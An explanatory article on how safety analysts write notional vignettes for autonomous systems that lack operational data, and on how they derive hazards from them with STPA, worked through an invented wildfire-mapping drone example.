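# Notional vignettes in the safety analysis of autonomous systems without operational data

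## What a notional vignette is and why safety analysts use one

A notional vignette is a short, invented mission episode with stated actors, conditions and events. Safety analysts use it as the input to a hazard analysis, in which they look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. They write vignettes mainly for autonomous systems, meaning aircraft, vehicles and vessels that choose their own actions without a person in continuous control. Analysts need vignettes most when a system has no operating history to study.

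Suppose a fire service wants four small uncrewed aircraft that will map a wildfire together, divide the area among themselves and send a live map to the crews on the ground. So far the aircraft exist only as a few pages of text and a drawing. Before it signs a contract, the service wants to know what could go wrong. If the aircraft were finished, the safety team would start from operational data, which are records of missions, faults, near misses and accidents from real use. This team has none, so it writes an episode. It is dusk, and three of the aircraft are over the northern edge of the fire. Smoke is blocking the fourth aircraft's cameras, its radio link to the ground drops for ninety seconds, and a crewed helicopter comes in low to drop water. The team can then ask what the fourth aircraft does during those ninety seconds, and how the helicopter pilot would learn where that aircraft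 is.

Social scientists also use the word "vignette" for the short stories they give survey respondents. They study the respondents' answers, while a safety analyst studies the system in the story.

### Scenario, vignette and concept of operations

The US Department of Defense's *Mission Engineering Guide* (2023) explains how to analyse whether a mix of forces, equipment and tactics would achieve a mission. Its glossary describes a vignette as "a narrow and specific ordered set of events", together with the behaviour and interactions of a particular set of systems, and adds that it is ideally a self-contained part of a scenario. The scenario is the wider setting, consisting of the mission, period, place, forces or users, and environment. Practitioners who follow the guide set out the scenario, then narrow it to the phase or segment relevant to their questions.

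So analysts choose the question first and use it to decide what goes into the vignette. The guide's running example is the defence of a base in 2040. One sample study is about what happens if a quarter of the friendly assets are unavailable, and another is about how alternative navigation technologies would affect the outcome. The two studies share a scenario but need different vignettes. The first vignette has to state which assets are missing and when, and the second has to include whatever interferes with the navigation signal.

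The guide is about mission success, and its glossary has no entry for "hazard" or "loss". Safety analysts use the same form of vignette to study how losses could happen. In the invented wildfire example, a mission engineer would want to know how quickly four aircraft can map the fire, and might reasonably leave out the helicopter. A safety analyst would want to know how one of the four aircraft could end up in the helicopter's path.

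A concept of operations describes who will use a planned system, how they will use it and under what conditions. (The guide defines it in more military terms, as a statement of what a commander intends to accomplish and how, with the resources available.) The concept of operations contains general statements, such as that one operator will supervise all four aircraft and that an aircraft that loses contact will return to base. A vignette applies those statements to a single occasion with particular conditions.

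Before a system is built, the concept of operations may be the only description of how it will be used, and it is often a poor one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists concepts of operations that are too broad, too narrow, incomplete or inconsistent among the main difficulties of testing autonomous systems. Writing a vignette exposes some of these gaps. For example, a vignette in which a helicopter is in the aircraft's way can reveal that the instruction "return to base" doesn't specify a height for the flight home.

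### Losses and hazards

Safety engineers use the word "hazard" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where the smoke would count as one and perhaps the helicopter too. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives definitions that suit work with vignettes. It teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a problem of control and not only of broken parts.

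A loss, in their terms, is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury, damage, pollution or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. In their example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers control neither, but they do control the release, so the release is the hazard.

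The definition excludes several things that people often list as hazards. Smoke and wind are part of the surroundings, and engine failure is a possible cause of a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify either, because although flight can end in a loss, nobody wants to prevent an aircraft from flying. For the invented wildfire system, one hazard would be two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. This could lead to the deaths of the helicopter crew and the failure of the mapping mission, which are the losses.

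Hazards in this sense can arise even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 landing in Moscow in which a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and without that signal the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. A table of component failure rates would not reveal this hazard. An analyst could have found it with a vignette that included a soft touchdown, a crosswind and a short runway, because the danger came from the combination of conditions.

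### Four reasons for missing records

Analysts can lack operational data because the system has not been built, because its records are secret, because the events that matter are rare, or because the system or its use has changed since the records were made. A vignette helps in all four cases, but not equally.

A notional vignette helps most when the system has not been built. Records from older crewed aircraft are a weak substitute for operational data because the pilots of those aircraft watched the conditions and adjusted, which the new software will have to do itself. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook similarly notes that planners find it hard to envision how teams of people and autonomous machines will operate when there are no experienced operators or past battles to learn from. A vignette gives analysts a hypothetical use of the system to examine. It cannot show what the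 aircraft would do, since nobody has decided that yet, but it shows the designers what they have to decide.

Secrecy is a different problem because the evidence exists but somebody else holds it. Armed forces classify their records, and adversaries hide theirs and plant false ones. Companies also withhold data. The guidebook warns government testers that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share them, so even an official evaluator can be an outsider. An outsider can build a vignette from public information and circulate it freely because it describes no real mission. But it still stands in for facts that other people could check. If the analysts later gain access to the records, they should test the vignette against them before relying on it further.

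Even a team with full access to operational data can have too little of it to check the estimated rate of a rare failure. In a case that Leveson and Thomas report, the manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Analysts could hardly have caught a bad estimate from flight records in advance. A hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 365,000 hours a year, so at the manufacturer's rate it would average one venting in about 27 years. If the fleet had no venting in its first year, the usual 95 percent confidence bound for zero events, three divided by the number of hours, would exclude only rates worse than about one in 120,000 hours, about eighty times the estimate.

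Combinations of conditions are rarer still. The testing guidebook lists weather, terrain, traffic, adversaries and teammates among the things that vary, and estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations. No fleet will encounter most of them. An analyst writing a vignette can easily place a rare event in the middle of a mission and follow what comes next. In the battery case, the aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the same battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered it, and smoke could not be directed effectively away from the cabin. An analyst who starts from "a battery vents in flight" has a fair chance of finding that dependency, whatever the true rate of venting. A vignette can show that an event could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

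Even good records of a system's past use can mislead analysts when that use changes. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Operators later needed to hit moving vehicles and developed techniques for doing so, but data from the earlier use would have been a poor guide to the new one. The same problem could arise with an autonomous surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS, if a force bought it for a minor conflict and then needed it in a major one where the enemy jams the signal. Vignettes are well suited to this kind of change because an analyst can describe the new use before anyone attempts it.

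Notional vignettes work less well for a system that changes itself. Some machine-learning components can keep adapting after delivery, though this is not yet common, according to the guidebook. Its hypothetical example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces, a change so slight that people might barely notice it. An analyst could write a vignette set on brown ground, but would have little reason to until someone suspected the habit.

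### Why analysts do not wait for data

The usual argument for starting safety analysis before a prototype flies and records accumulate is that it costs less. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting at the concept stage, so that safety requirements shape the architecture and nobody has to rework a finished design. The testing guidebook makes the same case for operational modelling, a related practice in which engineers draw storyboards of a system's tasks and check them with future users. According to the guidebook, this modelling should reduce costly redesign, but it takes time at the start and depends on experts who may be unavailable or wrong.

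The invented wildfire system shows why a flaw takes more work to fix later in development. Suppose the concept has an aircraft climb when it loses its radio link, and the vignette shows that the climb passes through the height at which helicopters approach. At the concept stage, the team can fix this by changing a sentence. Two years later, the climb is in the flight software, the radios are in the airframe and the supplier has a contract, so the same change requires new code and another round of tests.

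By then the easiest remedy is a procedure, in which the fire service tells helicopter pilots to stay clear or tells the operator to land all four aircraft whenever a helicopter approaches. The hazard is still in the design, and safety now depends on people remembering a rule at dusk while the radio is busy. This is a weak arrangement for any system and a worse one for an autonomous system, which may have no user in a position to carry out the procedure. The guidebook observes that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

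*A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), a case study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, notes that analysts can apply STPA very early in development, when information about the system is scarce. It adds that for something as complex as helicopter operations, the method can yield up to a few thousand requirements, and that engineers lack frameworks for ranking them. A team that starts early therefore has many requirements to sort through, including some for features that will later be dropped from the design.

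### The analyst invents the situation

The harder problem with vignettes is that analysts invent them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which offers patterns for arguing that a system is acceptably safe, separates accidents from what it calls functional hazards. Analysts can describe accidents in generic terms, by their severity and the number of people they affect. Functional hazards, such as an incomplete sensor picture or a wrongly classified waypoint, depend on the particular system and even the mission. An analyst who invents the mission therefore partly determines which hazards can turn up before the analysis begins. Operational data have less of this weakness, because real use includes situations that nobody would have thought to invent.

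Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The region depends on car ferries, and when the ferries sailed, the device disabled the rental cars parked on board. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A one-paragraph vignette about a customer taking a rental car on a ferry would probably have been enough to expose the flaw, without data or simulation, but only if someone had thought to consider ferries.

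The Department of Defense's mission guide accepts that practitioners may need to make reasonable assumptions where data are missing, and tells them to document those assumptions. A reviewer can then see that the smoke, the lost link and the helicopter in the invented wildfire episode were choices, but not what another team would have chosen. If this team had left out the helicopter, it might never have considered separation from crewed aircraft, and its report could have looked just as thorough.

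## How a vignette is written

Safety analysts can use most of the Department of Defense's mission guide to write a vignette, but they have to adapt it in two places. The guide calls for measures of mission success, and a safety team uses its list of losses instead. The guide is also written for teams with a good supply of data, and warns that the process may not be possible without relevant and trustworthy sources. Teams can expect to repeat the steps, since later steps produce information that changes the earlier ones.

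### The decision, the setting and the conditions

The team first writes down the decision the analysis will inform, then one or more questions that narrow it. In the invented wildfire example, the decision is whether the fire service should sign the contract. A usable question would be whether one operator can keep four uncrewed aircraft clear of the crewed aircraft working on the same fire.

Next the team fixes the mission, period, place and actors. Dahmann and Parasidis (2024), in *Mission Engineering*, work through this step with an invented Canadian invasion of Washington state in 2040. They divide the scenario into three vignettes: a two-day air strike on Seattle, a six-day advance by ground troops, and a two-week fight for the city. They analyse only the advance because they are studying how to stop the troops on the way. Six days suits a study of how many troops get through, but a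 safety analyst who has to judge single commands needs a much shorter episode, often only minutes long.

The list of actors should include people and machines that have nothing to do with the mission. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) calls encounters with them "non-mission interactions" and tells analysts to consider them explicitly. The helicopter in the invented wildfire example is one such actor.

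The team then lists the conditions, which the Department of Defense sorts into four groups:

- Physical conditions include terrain and weather. For the wildfire, the main one is smoke.
- Operational conditions are circumstances that affect how people use the system and what the commander decides, such as the operator's workload.
- Functional conditions cover the forces assigned, the threats, the chain of command and the timing of actions. The tanker's schedule belongs here.
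- Informational conditions appear in the guide without examples. For the wildfire, they would include the state of the radio link and the age of the images on the map.

The groups overlap, and it matters little which one a condition goes in as long as it is listed. The word "threat" needs more care because the guide's glossary defines it by what an adversary can do and explicitly excludes natural factors and component failures. A safety team that built its vignette around threats in this sense would have almost nothing to write about a wildfire.

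### Tasks first, then who performs them

Once the setting is in place, the team lists the tasks in order, without saying who does each one. The guide calls this a mission thread. The team then assigns a person, system or organisation to each task to produce a mission engineering thread.

Dahmann and Parasidis use a standard military thread with six tasks: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In their baseline version, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft finds a tank brigade, analysts on the ground use images from a second aircraft to confirm what it is, and a command post picks the weapon. In the alternative version, an autonomous aircraft helps with finding, tracking and assessing. The six tasks stay the same, so safety analysts can see which work has moved from one performer to another.

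This separation is especially useful for autonomous systems. When a task moves from a person to software, the small judgements that the person made along the way may not move with it, and the analyst can use the thread to see where to look for them. In the invented wildfire example, the tasks around an air tanker's visit might be to warn of the drop, clear the area, confirm that it is clear, make the drop and reopen the area. The operator gives the warning and the tanker crew makes the drop, but any of three parties could confirm that the area is clear: the operator from a screen, the tanker pilot by eye, or the aircraft by reporting their own positions. If the concept of operations does not assign this task to anyone, the team has found a gap before starting the hazard analysis.

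The Department of Defense allows practitioners to leave a task unassigned if it is not central to the question and the team documents its assumptions. Safety analysts should do this sparingly, because hazards commonly arise when nobody performs a task.

The Department of Defense's *Mission Architecture Style Guide* (2025), an appendix to the mission guide, recommends drawing the normal flow of a mission and recording notable departures as notes for later analysis. This keeps the diagram readable, but safety teams should be careful with the advice because the notes are more valuable to them than the diagram.

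### Why the team has to play the episode through

In *Scenario Design for Verification and Validation, Hardware Testing and Operations Research* (2017), Sam Waugh arranges much of the same material in three levels. Waugh works for Australia's defence research agency. The paper is about testing the data that technicians load into a fighter aircraft before a mission, such as which radars it is likely to encounter.

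The strategic level sets out who is in conflict, why, when and where. In Waugh's example, Tasmania secedes from Australia, partly because it has no team in the national football league, and a foreign power sends fighters and missiles to Hobart. The story fixes a date, a region and a list of forces, though Waugh calls it "patently ludicrous". The operational level defines a specific mission within that setting, with its rules and participants. At the tactical level, the writer gives each side's starting position, route, fuel, tactics and mistaken beliefs about the other side, then an example of how the encounter unfolds. Waugh calls the three levels together a scenario. A vignette corresponds roughly to the operational and tactical levels.

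Waugh considers the example of the tactical flow essential, "at a minimum as a check of consistency". The conditions in a list can each be plausible but impossible in combination. For instance, aircraft may have to fly so far that they need a refuelling aircraft nobody has included. A simulation would generate the flow automatically and might expose the problem, but in a paper analysis somebody has to write the flow out.

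Suppose that in a first draft of the invented wildfire vignette, the operator orders the aircraft out of a three-kilometre stretch of the fire's edge two minutes before a tanker arrives. At 15 metres per second, an aircraft at the far end needs 200 seconds to leave, so it would still be there when the tanker arrived. Before changing the draft, the team has to find out where the two minutes came from. If the writer made the number up, the team corrects it. But if it came from the concept of operations, the draft correctly describes an unsafe concept, and changing the number would hide the problem.

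Waugh's instruction to record each side's mistaken beliefs about the other is also worth adopting where there is no enemy. An operator may believe that an aircraft has left when it has not. If the vignette describes only the true positions, the analyst cannot see why the operator would then tell the tanker to proceed.

### Missing data, surrogates and the log

When data sets are missing, the Department of Defense's guide advises practitioners to search widely across government, universities, industry and the national laboratories. They should check where any data they find came from, when it was last updated, and how complete and trustworthy it is. If the search fails, the guide permits reasonable assumptions. It does not explain what makes an assumption reasonable, which is a problem for a safety team whose vignette will consist mostly of assumptions.

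The guide's glossary defines an assumption as something that planners take to be true without positive proof and need in order to continue planning. The second condition can be used as a test: if the team can follow the episode to its end without a particular assumption, it can probably leave that assumption out.

An assumption log should record where each assumption came from and who could check it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining operating scenarios* treats assumptions as part of a scenario's definition and adds that their validity may need monitoring throughout the system's life. If the fire service later gives its operator a second job, for example, the log shows which conclusions depended on the operator having only one. Unrecorded assumptions are harder to deal with. One stated goal of the technique in *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept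 Development* is to find them in early concepts.

Many assumptions are surrogate data, which Waugh describes as data that stand in for a system about which little is directly known. An intelligence agency may know that a radar exists without knowing all its modes, so analysts infer the rest from other radars. Waugh observes that empty fields are therefore the least likely problem in a data file, because somebody will have filled them with surrogate values. But an inferred value looks just like a measured one. In the invented wildfire example, the team might take the aircraft's speed from a survey drone already on the market. The log should name that drone so that readers know nobody has measured the planned aircraft's speed.

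### What each source brings in unnoticed

Military teams take much of a vignette from doctrine, operational plans and intelligence assessments. Dahmann and Parasidis note that the analysis team typically does not write the mission description. According to the Department of Defense's style guide, most source documents do not set out a vignette cleanly, so modellers have to infer parts of it and ask experts to review the result. The guide also cautions that tactics in practice may go beyond what doctrine covers. A vignette based on doctrine alone therefore tends to assume that people follow procedure even when they are very busy.

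Data from similar systems reflect the circumstances in which they were collected. For example, a survey drone's record in gusty wind may look good because its pilot landed early whenever the trees started moving. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that anyone who stores a data set describe how it was first used, so that later users can judge whether it fits a new purpose.

Past incidents are the best source of combinations of circumstances that nobody would have invented. But an incident enters the records only if somebody noticed and reported it, so a near miss that neither pilot saw goes unrecorded. A writer who adapts a report about a crewed aircraft can also easily remove the pilot but still assume that the aircraft knows what the pilot noticed. Because the writer knows how the incident ended, they tend to include only the details that led to that ending.

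Experts know how people work in practice, including the shortcuts that are not in any manual. They also tend to make a vignette resemble what they have seen before. Waugh gives the example of five threats in a straight line, which is unrealistic but could reveal how much a system can handle. Operators, Waugh says, are unlikely to see value in giving tactical advice on such an implausible test. Waugh adds that requirements from outside the team bring their own biases.

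The same experts usually check the finished vignette. Hawkins and colleagues want a range of experienced stakeholders to review operating scenarios, and suggest showing them simulations to help them understand the scenarios. They also suggest comparing the scenarios with data from the field, which a team without operational data cannot do, so the review matters more. For the invented wildfire vignette, the reviewers should include a tanker pilot and a ground crew leader as well as somebody who operates uncrewed aircraft. The team should ask them whether the episode could happen. If it asks whether the episode is typical, they will remove the rare events that make a vignette worth writing. When a reviewer removes something, such as a helicopter that "would never turn up unannounced", the log should record who removed it and why.

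### How much detail to include

A vignette with too little detail gives the analyst no context for judging a command. Whether an aircraft can safely climb depends on what is above it, and an analyst cannot determine that from a text that mentions only "four aircraft mapping a fire". Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of descriptions that are too coarse. An office robot's designers may list "walls" among its surroundings and overlook that some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall. A shuttle bus's designers may list "people", although the differences between children and adults affect whether the bus is safe.

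Too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. It can also settle questions that the analysis should leave open. The Department of Defense's style guide warns that breaking a mission thread down too far risks "premature design constraints". If the writer of the wildfire text specified that an aircraft climbs to 120 metres whenever it loses its link, they would be designing the lost-link behaviour, and the analysts might examine that design without considering whether the aircraft should climb at all.

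In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins start with a minimal description and add detail only when the safety analysis shows a need for it. They tried this on a robot that carries small packages around an office. Their first description of the surroundings included little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with walls, floors and doors. A structured review of possible deviations from the intended behaviour then showed that some stationary objects might be hard for the available sensors to detect. Once they had chosen the sensors, they added three such objects: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three under every lighting condition. The team found this limitation without cataloguing every object in the building.

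This is sensible advice, but Osborne and Hawkins demonstrated it on only one system. It also relies on the analysis to reveal which details are missing, and an analyst who reads "wall" may never consider that it could be glass. In the robot's case, the limits of the sensors prompted that question. A team working before anyone has chosen the sensors lacks that prompt and has to depend more on its reviewers.

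A writer can control detail by keeping the text short and listing separately whatever might vary. The Department of Defense's style guide similarly pairs a baseline with "excursions", which are versions with changed circumstances. In its example, a simplified account of a 1991 helicopter raid on Iraqi air defences, the baseline has clear weather and the excursion has a sandstorm. In the sandstorm, one group of helicopters has the added task of dropping light sticks to mark calibration points for another. A team should therefore play the episode through again after changing any condition, because the old sequence of events may no longer work.

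### The wildfire vignette and its log

The fire service's first idea for a vignette, also invented, had dusk, smoke, a lost link and a low helicopter all at once. That makes a vivid story, but if the analysis finds a hazard, it is hard to tell which of the conditions mattered. The team therefore writes a baseline in which nothing goes wrong:

> One operator at a command post, with no other task, supervises four uncrewed aircraft mapping the northern edge of a wildfire. The aircraft have divided the edge into four stretches, and each sends images over a good radio link to a live map that crews on the ground are using. Smoke hangs over the whole edge. A crewed air tanker is scheduled to drop retardant on the easternmost stretch, where Aircraft 4 is working. Ten minutes before the drop, the operator orders the aircraft to clear that stretch. Aircraft 4 leaves it, and the four aircraft divide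 the other three stretches among themselves. The tanker arrives on time and makes its drop. Its pilot radios the operator that the tanker is leaving, and the operator reopens the stretch. The aircraft divide the whole edge again, and one starts mapping the easternmost stretch.

The text gives no time of day, height or wind speed. A fixed time would rule out a night version, and a fixed height would settle part of the design. The first part of the invented assumption log lists the four conditions the team intends to vary.

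| Condition | Levels | Baseline | Reason for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Good, intermittent, lost | Good | The supplier's stated range covers the northern edge |
| Visibility | Clear, smoke, smoke at night | Smoke | Crews need the map most when they cannot see the fire's edge |
| Other traffic | None, scheduled tanker, unscheduled helicopter | Scheduled tanker | The fire service expects to use tankers on large fires |
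| Operator load | One task, two tasks, shift handover | One task | The concept of operations gives the operator no other duty |

The levels need definitions, or two analysts will read them differently. The link is intermittent if messages fail for a few seconds at a time, and lost if they fail for long enough that an aircraft starts its lost-link routine. An operator with two tasks also answers requests from the ground crews. During a shift handover, one operator briefs the next while the aircraft keep flying.

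The middle level can cause problems that the worst one does not. An intermittent link might deliver the order to clear the stretch to three aircraft but not the fourth, leaving them working from two different divisions of the fire's edge, whereas all four start the same routine if the link is lost altogether. Waugh suggests borrowing from the statistical design of experiments to decide which combinations of levels to analyse.

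The second part of the log lists what the team holds fixed in every version.

| Assumption | Where it came from | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft obey an order to clear a stretch as soon as they receive it | Concept of operations | The supplier, once the software exists |
| Ten minutes is long enough to clear a stretch | Surrogate: the speed of a survey drone already on the market | The supplier, in a flight trial |
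| The operator and the tanker pilot can talk by radio | The writer's guess | The fire service's radio technicians |
| A tanker stays over the stretch that the fire service has announced | Fire service procedures | Tanker pilots |

The reviewers should examine the third assumption most closely, because it has no source and the operator relies on the pilot's call before reopening the stretch. They also need to tell the team whether the service's tankers fly after dark. If the tankers don't, "smoke at night" and "scheduled tanker" cannot occur in the same version, although a tanker running late at dusk would be close enough to ask about.

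## How hazards are derived from a vignette

Analysts need a method to derive a system's hazards from the events in a vignette. STPA, the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, suits a system nobody has built, because analysts can start with little more than a description of who or what controls what. Older methods such as fault trees, which show the failures that could combine to cause an accident, need a fairly detailed design. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old, and argues that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

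In STPA's four steps, analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur. None of these steps requires a vignette. Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's braking system as their main example and take the situations they examine from the ordinary phases of a flight, such as take-off and landing. That works because everybody in aviation knows these phases. Nobody has yet flown four cooperating aircraft around a wildfire with an air tanker on its way, so the vignette has to provide the phases in the invented wildfire example.

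### Losses and hazards

The stakeholders choose the losses, and the analysts then write hazards that could lead to them. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, each hazard names the system and a condition to prevent, and ends with a link to one or more losses. It does not mention a component such as a brake or an engine, because that would steer the analysis towards one cause too early. It also omits the word "unsafe", since the hazard is meant to define what unsafe means. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards is probably too detailed.

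For the invented wildfire system, the team settles on two losses and three hazards:

- **L-1:** Someone in the air or on the ground dies or is injured.
- **L-2:** The mapping mission fails.
- **H-1:** An uncrewed aircraft flies closer than the minimum separation to another aircraft (L-1, L-2).
- **H-2:** The live map presents old images of the fire's edge as current (L-1, L-2).
- **H-3:** An uncrewed aircraft in flight has too little energy left to reach a landing site (L-1, L-2).

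The team could have written H-3 without a vignette, because it applies to anything that flies. H-1 also applies to the four aircraft on their own, but the vignette makes it more serious by adding a crewed tanker that they could collide with. H-2 depends most on the vignette, where it can lead to a death because crews on the ground are using the map in smoke that hides the fire from them. If the only users were insurers assessing the damage a week later, an old image would only be a nuisance.

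The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. H-1 becomes "an uncrewed aircraft must keep at least the minimum separation from every other aircraft". The constraint does not specify how the aircraft will do this. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution such as a collision avoidance system at this stage, because the team may then overlook a better one.

### The control structure

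A control structure is a diagram of controllers and the things they control. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. A controller can be a person, a team, an organisation or a piece of software. Each has a control algorithm, which is how it chooses its commands, and a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. In a person, these are roughly the procedures and the mental model. Many accidents begin when the process model is wrong, for example when a pilot thinks the aircraft is climbing but it is descending.

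Leveson and Thomas set the minimum for the diagram at one controller, one command and one controlled process. Analysts add detail as designers make decisions. To work out what feedback a controller needs, analysts begin with its responsibilities. For example, an automatic braking system that has to release and reapply the brakes when an aircraft skids must detect the skid, so it needs feedback such as wheel speed.

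In the invented wildfire vignette, the four aircraft "divide the other three stretches among themselves" after the operator closes the easternmost one. The text does not mention anyone checking the result, but the team must decide whether anyone does before it can draw the diagram. Suppose the fire service decides that the onboard software will propose a new flight plan and the operator will approve it. An aircraft leaves a closed stretch as soon as it receives the order, then circles nearby until the operator approves a plan that includes a task for it. The other aircraft continue with the last approved plan. The team adds this arrangement to the vignette and the assumption log, and draws two levels of control.

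| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | To the planning software: clear a stretch, reopen a stretch, approve the new flight plan | Proposed flight plan, position of each uncrewed aircraft, live map |
| Planning software on the four aircraft | To each aircraft's flight controls: fly this route | Position, energy left, state of the radio link |

The tanker is outside this hierarchy because the operator has no authority over it. Its pilot and the operator exchange information by radio, which analysts would draw as a horizontal arrow. The operator is still responsible for keeping the uncrewed aircraft away from the tanker, and so must know where the tanker is, but has only a schedule and a radio call, neither of which gives its position. Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing a control structure sometimes makes this kind of flaw obvious before the analysis itself begins.

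Most of the diagram comes from the concept of operations and the fire service's decision. The vignette adds the tanker pilot and the ground crews. It also places the closed stretch right beside one that an aircraft is still mapping. An analyst who looked only at the diagram would not know this, because a control structure does not normally show distances or physical positions.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

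Analysts next take each command in the control structure and look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities:

- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives the command.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long. This applies only to commands that have a duration, such as holding the brakes on.

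Analysts have to state the context in which a command is unsafe, because a command that was always unsafe would never get into a design. For example, automatic braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off. A complete entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. "The automatic brake provides the brake command during a normal take-off" needs only the hazard to be complete. "The automatic brake provides the brake command, resulting in a collision" is incomplete because it gives the outcome instead of the context.

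The context has to be the true state, not what the controller believes. An operator's mistaken belief that the tanker has left belongs in the next step, as a possible reason for the command. Analysts also keep an entry even when a safeguard exists. The tanker pilot might see a small aircraft and avoid it, but the operator still should not send one into the tanker's path.

In the invented wildfire example, the team takes the command "approve the new flight plan" through the four types.

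| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | What it takes from the vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | **UCA-1:** The operator does not approve the new flight plan when the easternmost stretch has reopened and no aircraft is mapping it | H-2 | The closure and reopening, and the crews who rely on the map |
| Given | **UCA-2:** The operator approves a new flight plan that sends an aircraft into the easternmost stretch while the tanker is over it | H-1 | The tanker and its place in the sequence |
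| Too early, too late or out of order | **UCA-3:** The operator approves the new flight plan after an aircraft has used so much energy waiting that it cannot fly its route and land | H-3 | Very little, since any plan can go out of date while it waits |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because the operator approves a plan with a single message | None | Nothing |

The last row should be checked again, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to verify every entry they mark as not applicable. The operator sends the approval only once, but it stays in force until another plan replaces it. If the tanker came back for a second drop, the approved plan could remain in force for too long. Under their scheme, this would be a missing or late command to cancel the plan. The control structure has no such command, so the team has found another gap.

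Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete", which is reasonable, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command can otherwise go wrong only in its timing or duration. They treat a command that is too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction as a version of the second type. But a complete list of types does not give the analyst a complete list of contexts. The context "while the tanker is over it" came from the vignette, and the analyst could not have derived it from the four types.

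### Loss scenarios

In the final step, analysts explain how each unsafe control action could occur. They call each explanation a loss scenario. A loss scenario is an output of the analysis, unlike the vignette, which is an input.

There are two kinds of loss scenario. In the first, the controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one. The controller may have broken down, its decision rules may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. If the process model is wrong, the analyst must also ask why the feedback was missing, late, incorrect or misread. In the second, the controller gives the right command, but it does not have the intended effect. The message may get lost, the equipment may respond slowly, or another controller may override the command.

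Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", without a story that connects them. Analysts who do this tend to miss how several factors combine. A vignette helps because it already contains a sequence of events into which the causes must fit.

The wildfire team writes one loss scenario of each kind, both invented and both leading to H-1:

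- **LS-1:** The tanker makes its drop, and its pilot radios the operator that the tanker is leaving. The operator takes this to mean that the stretch is empty, reopens it and approves a plan that sends an aircraft back in. The tanker is still turning over the stretch. The operator's screen does not show its position, and in the smoke the pilot cannot see the small aircraft in time.
- **LS-2:** The tanker is on its way. The operator reads a proposed plan for the three open stretches, sees that it keeps every aircraft out of the tanker's path, and approves it. Meanwhile the fire has moved and the planning software has revised the plan. The approval does not identify a version, so the aircraft apply it to the revised plan. Under that plan, the aircraft on the neighbouring stretch turns round beyond the end of its own stretch, over the closed one, as the tanker arrives.

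No component fails in either scenario. LS-1 depends on the word "leaving" in the vignette, because the pilot reports that the tanker "is leaving" and the operator hears that it has left. In LS-2, the confusion over versions comes from the control structure and could happen on any mission, but the layout of the stretches and the tanker's arrival make it dangerous here. The danger also requires the software to let aircraft cross a closed stretch while barring them from mapping it. The vignette's order to "clear that stretch" could mean this, or it could mean that aircraft must stay out entirely.

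### Thomas's patterns for finding gaps

An analyst can write two good loss scenarios and not know how many others are missing. John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, quotes a complaint that the search for unsafe control actions works well but the search for loss scenarios "feels ad-hoc". In response, his *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024) gives the search for loss scenarios, the last step of STPA, a fixed structure.

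The structure consists of four patterns, one for each part of a control loop: the controller, the feedback, the path that carries commands, and the controlled process. In each pattern, what goes into that part is adequate and what comes out is unsafe. The analyst fills in the pattern with the words of the unsafe control action. For UCA-2 in the invented wildfire analysis, the result looks like this:

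| Part at fault | What goes in | What comes out | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The operator's information correctly shows the tanker over the stretch | The operator approves a plan that sends an aircraft there | Nothing |
| Feedback | The tanker is over the stretch | The operator's information does not show it | LS-1 |
| Command path | The operator approves only a plan that avoids the stretch | The aircraft receive approval for a plan that enters it | LS-2 |
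| Controlled process | The aircraft receive no approval for a plan that enters the stretch | One of them enters it anyway | Nothing |

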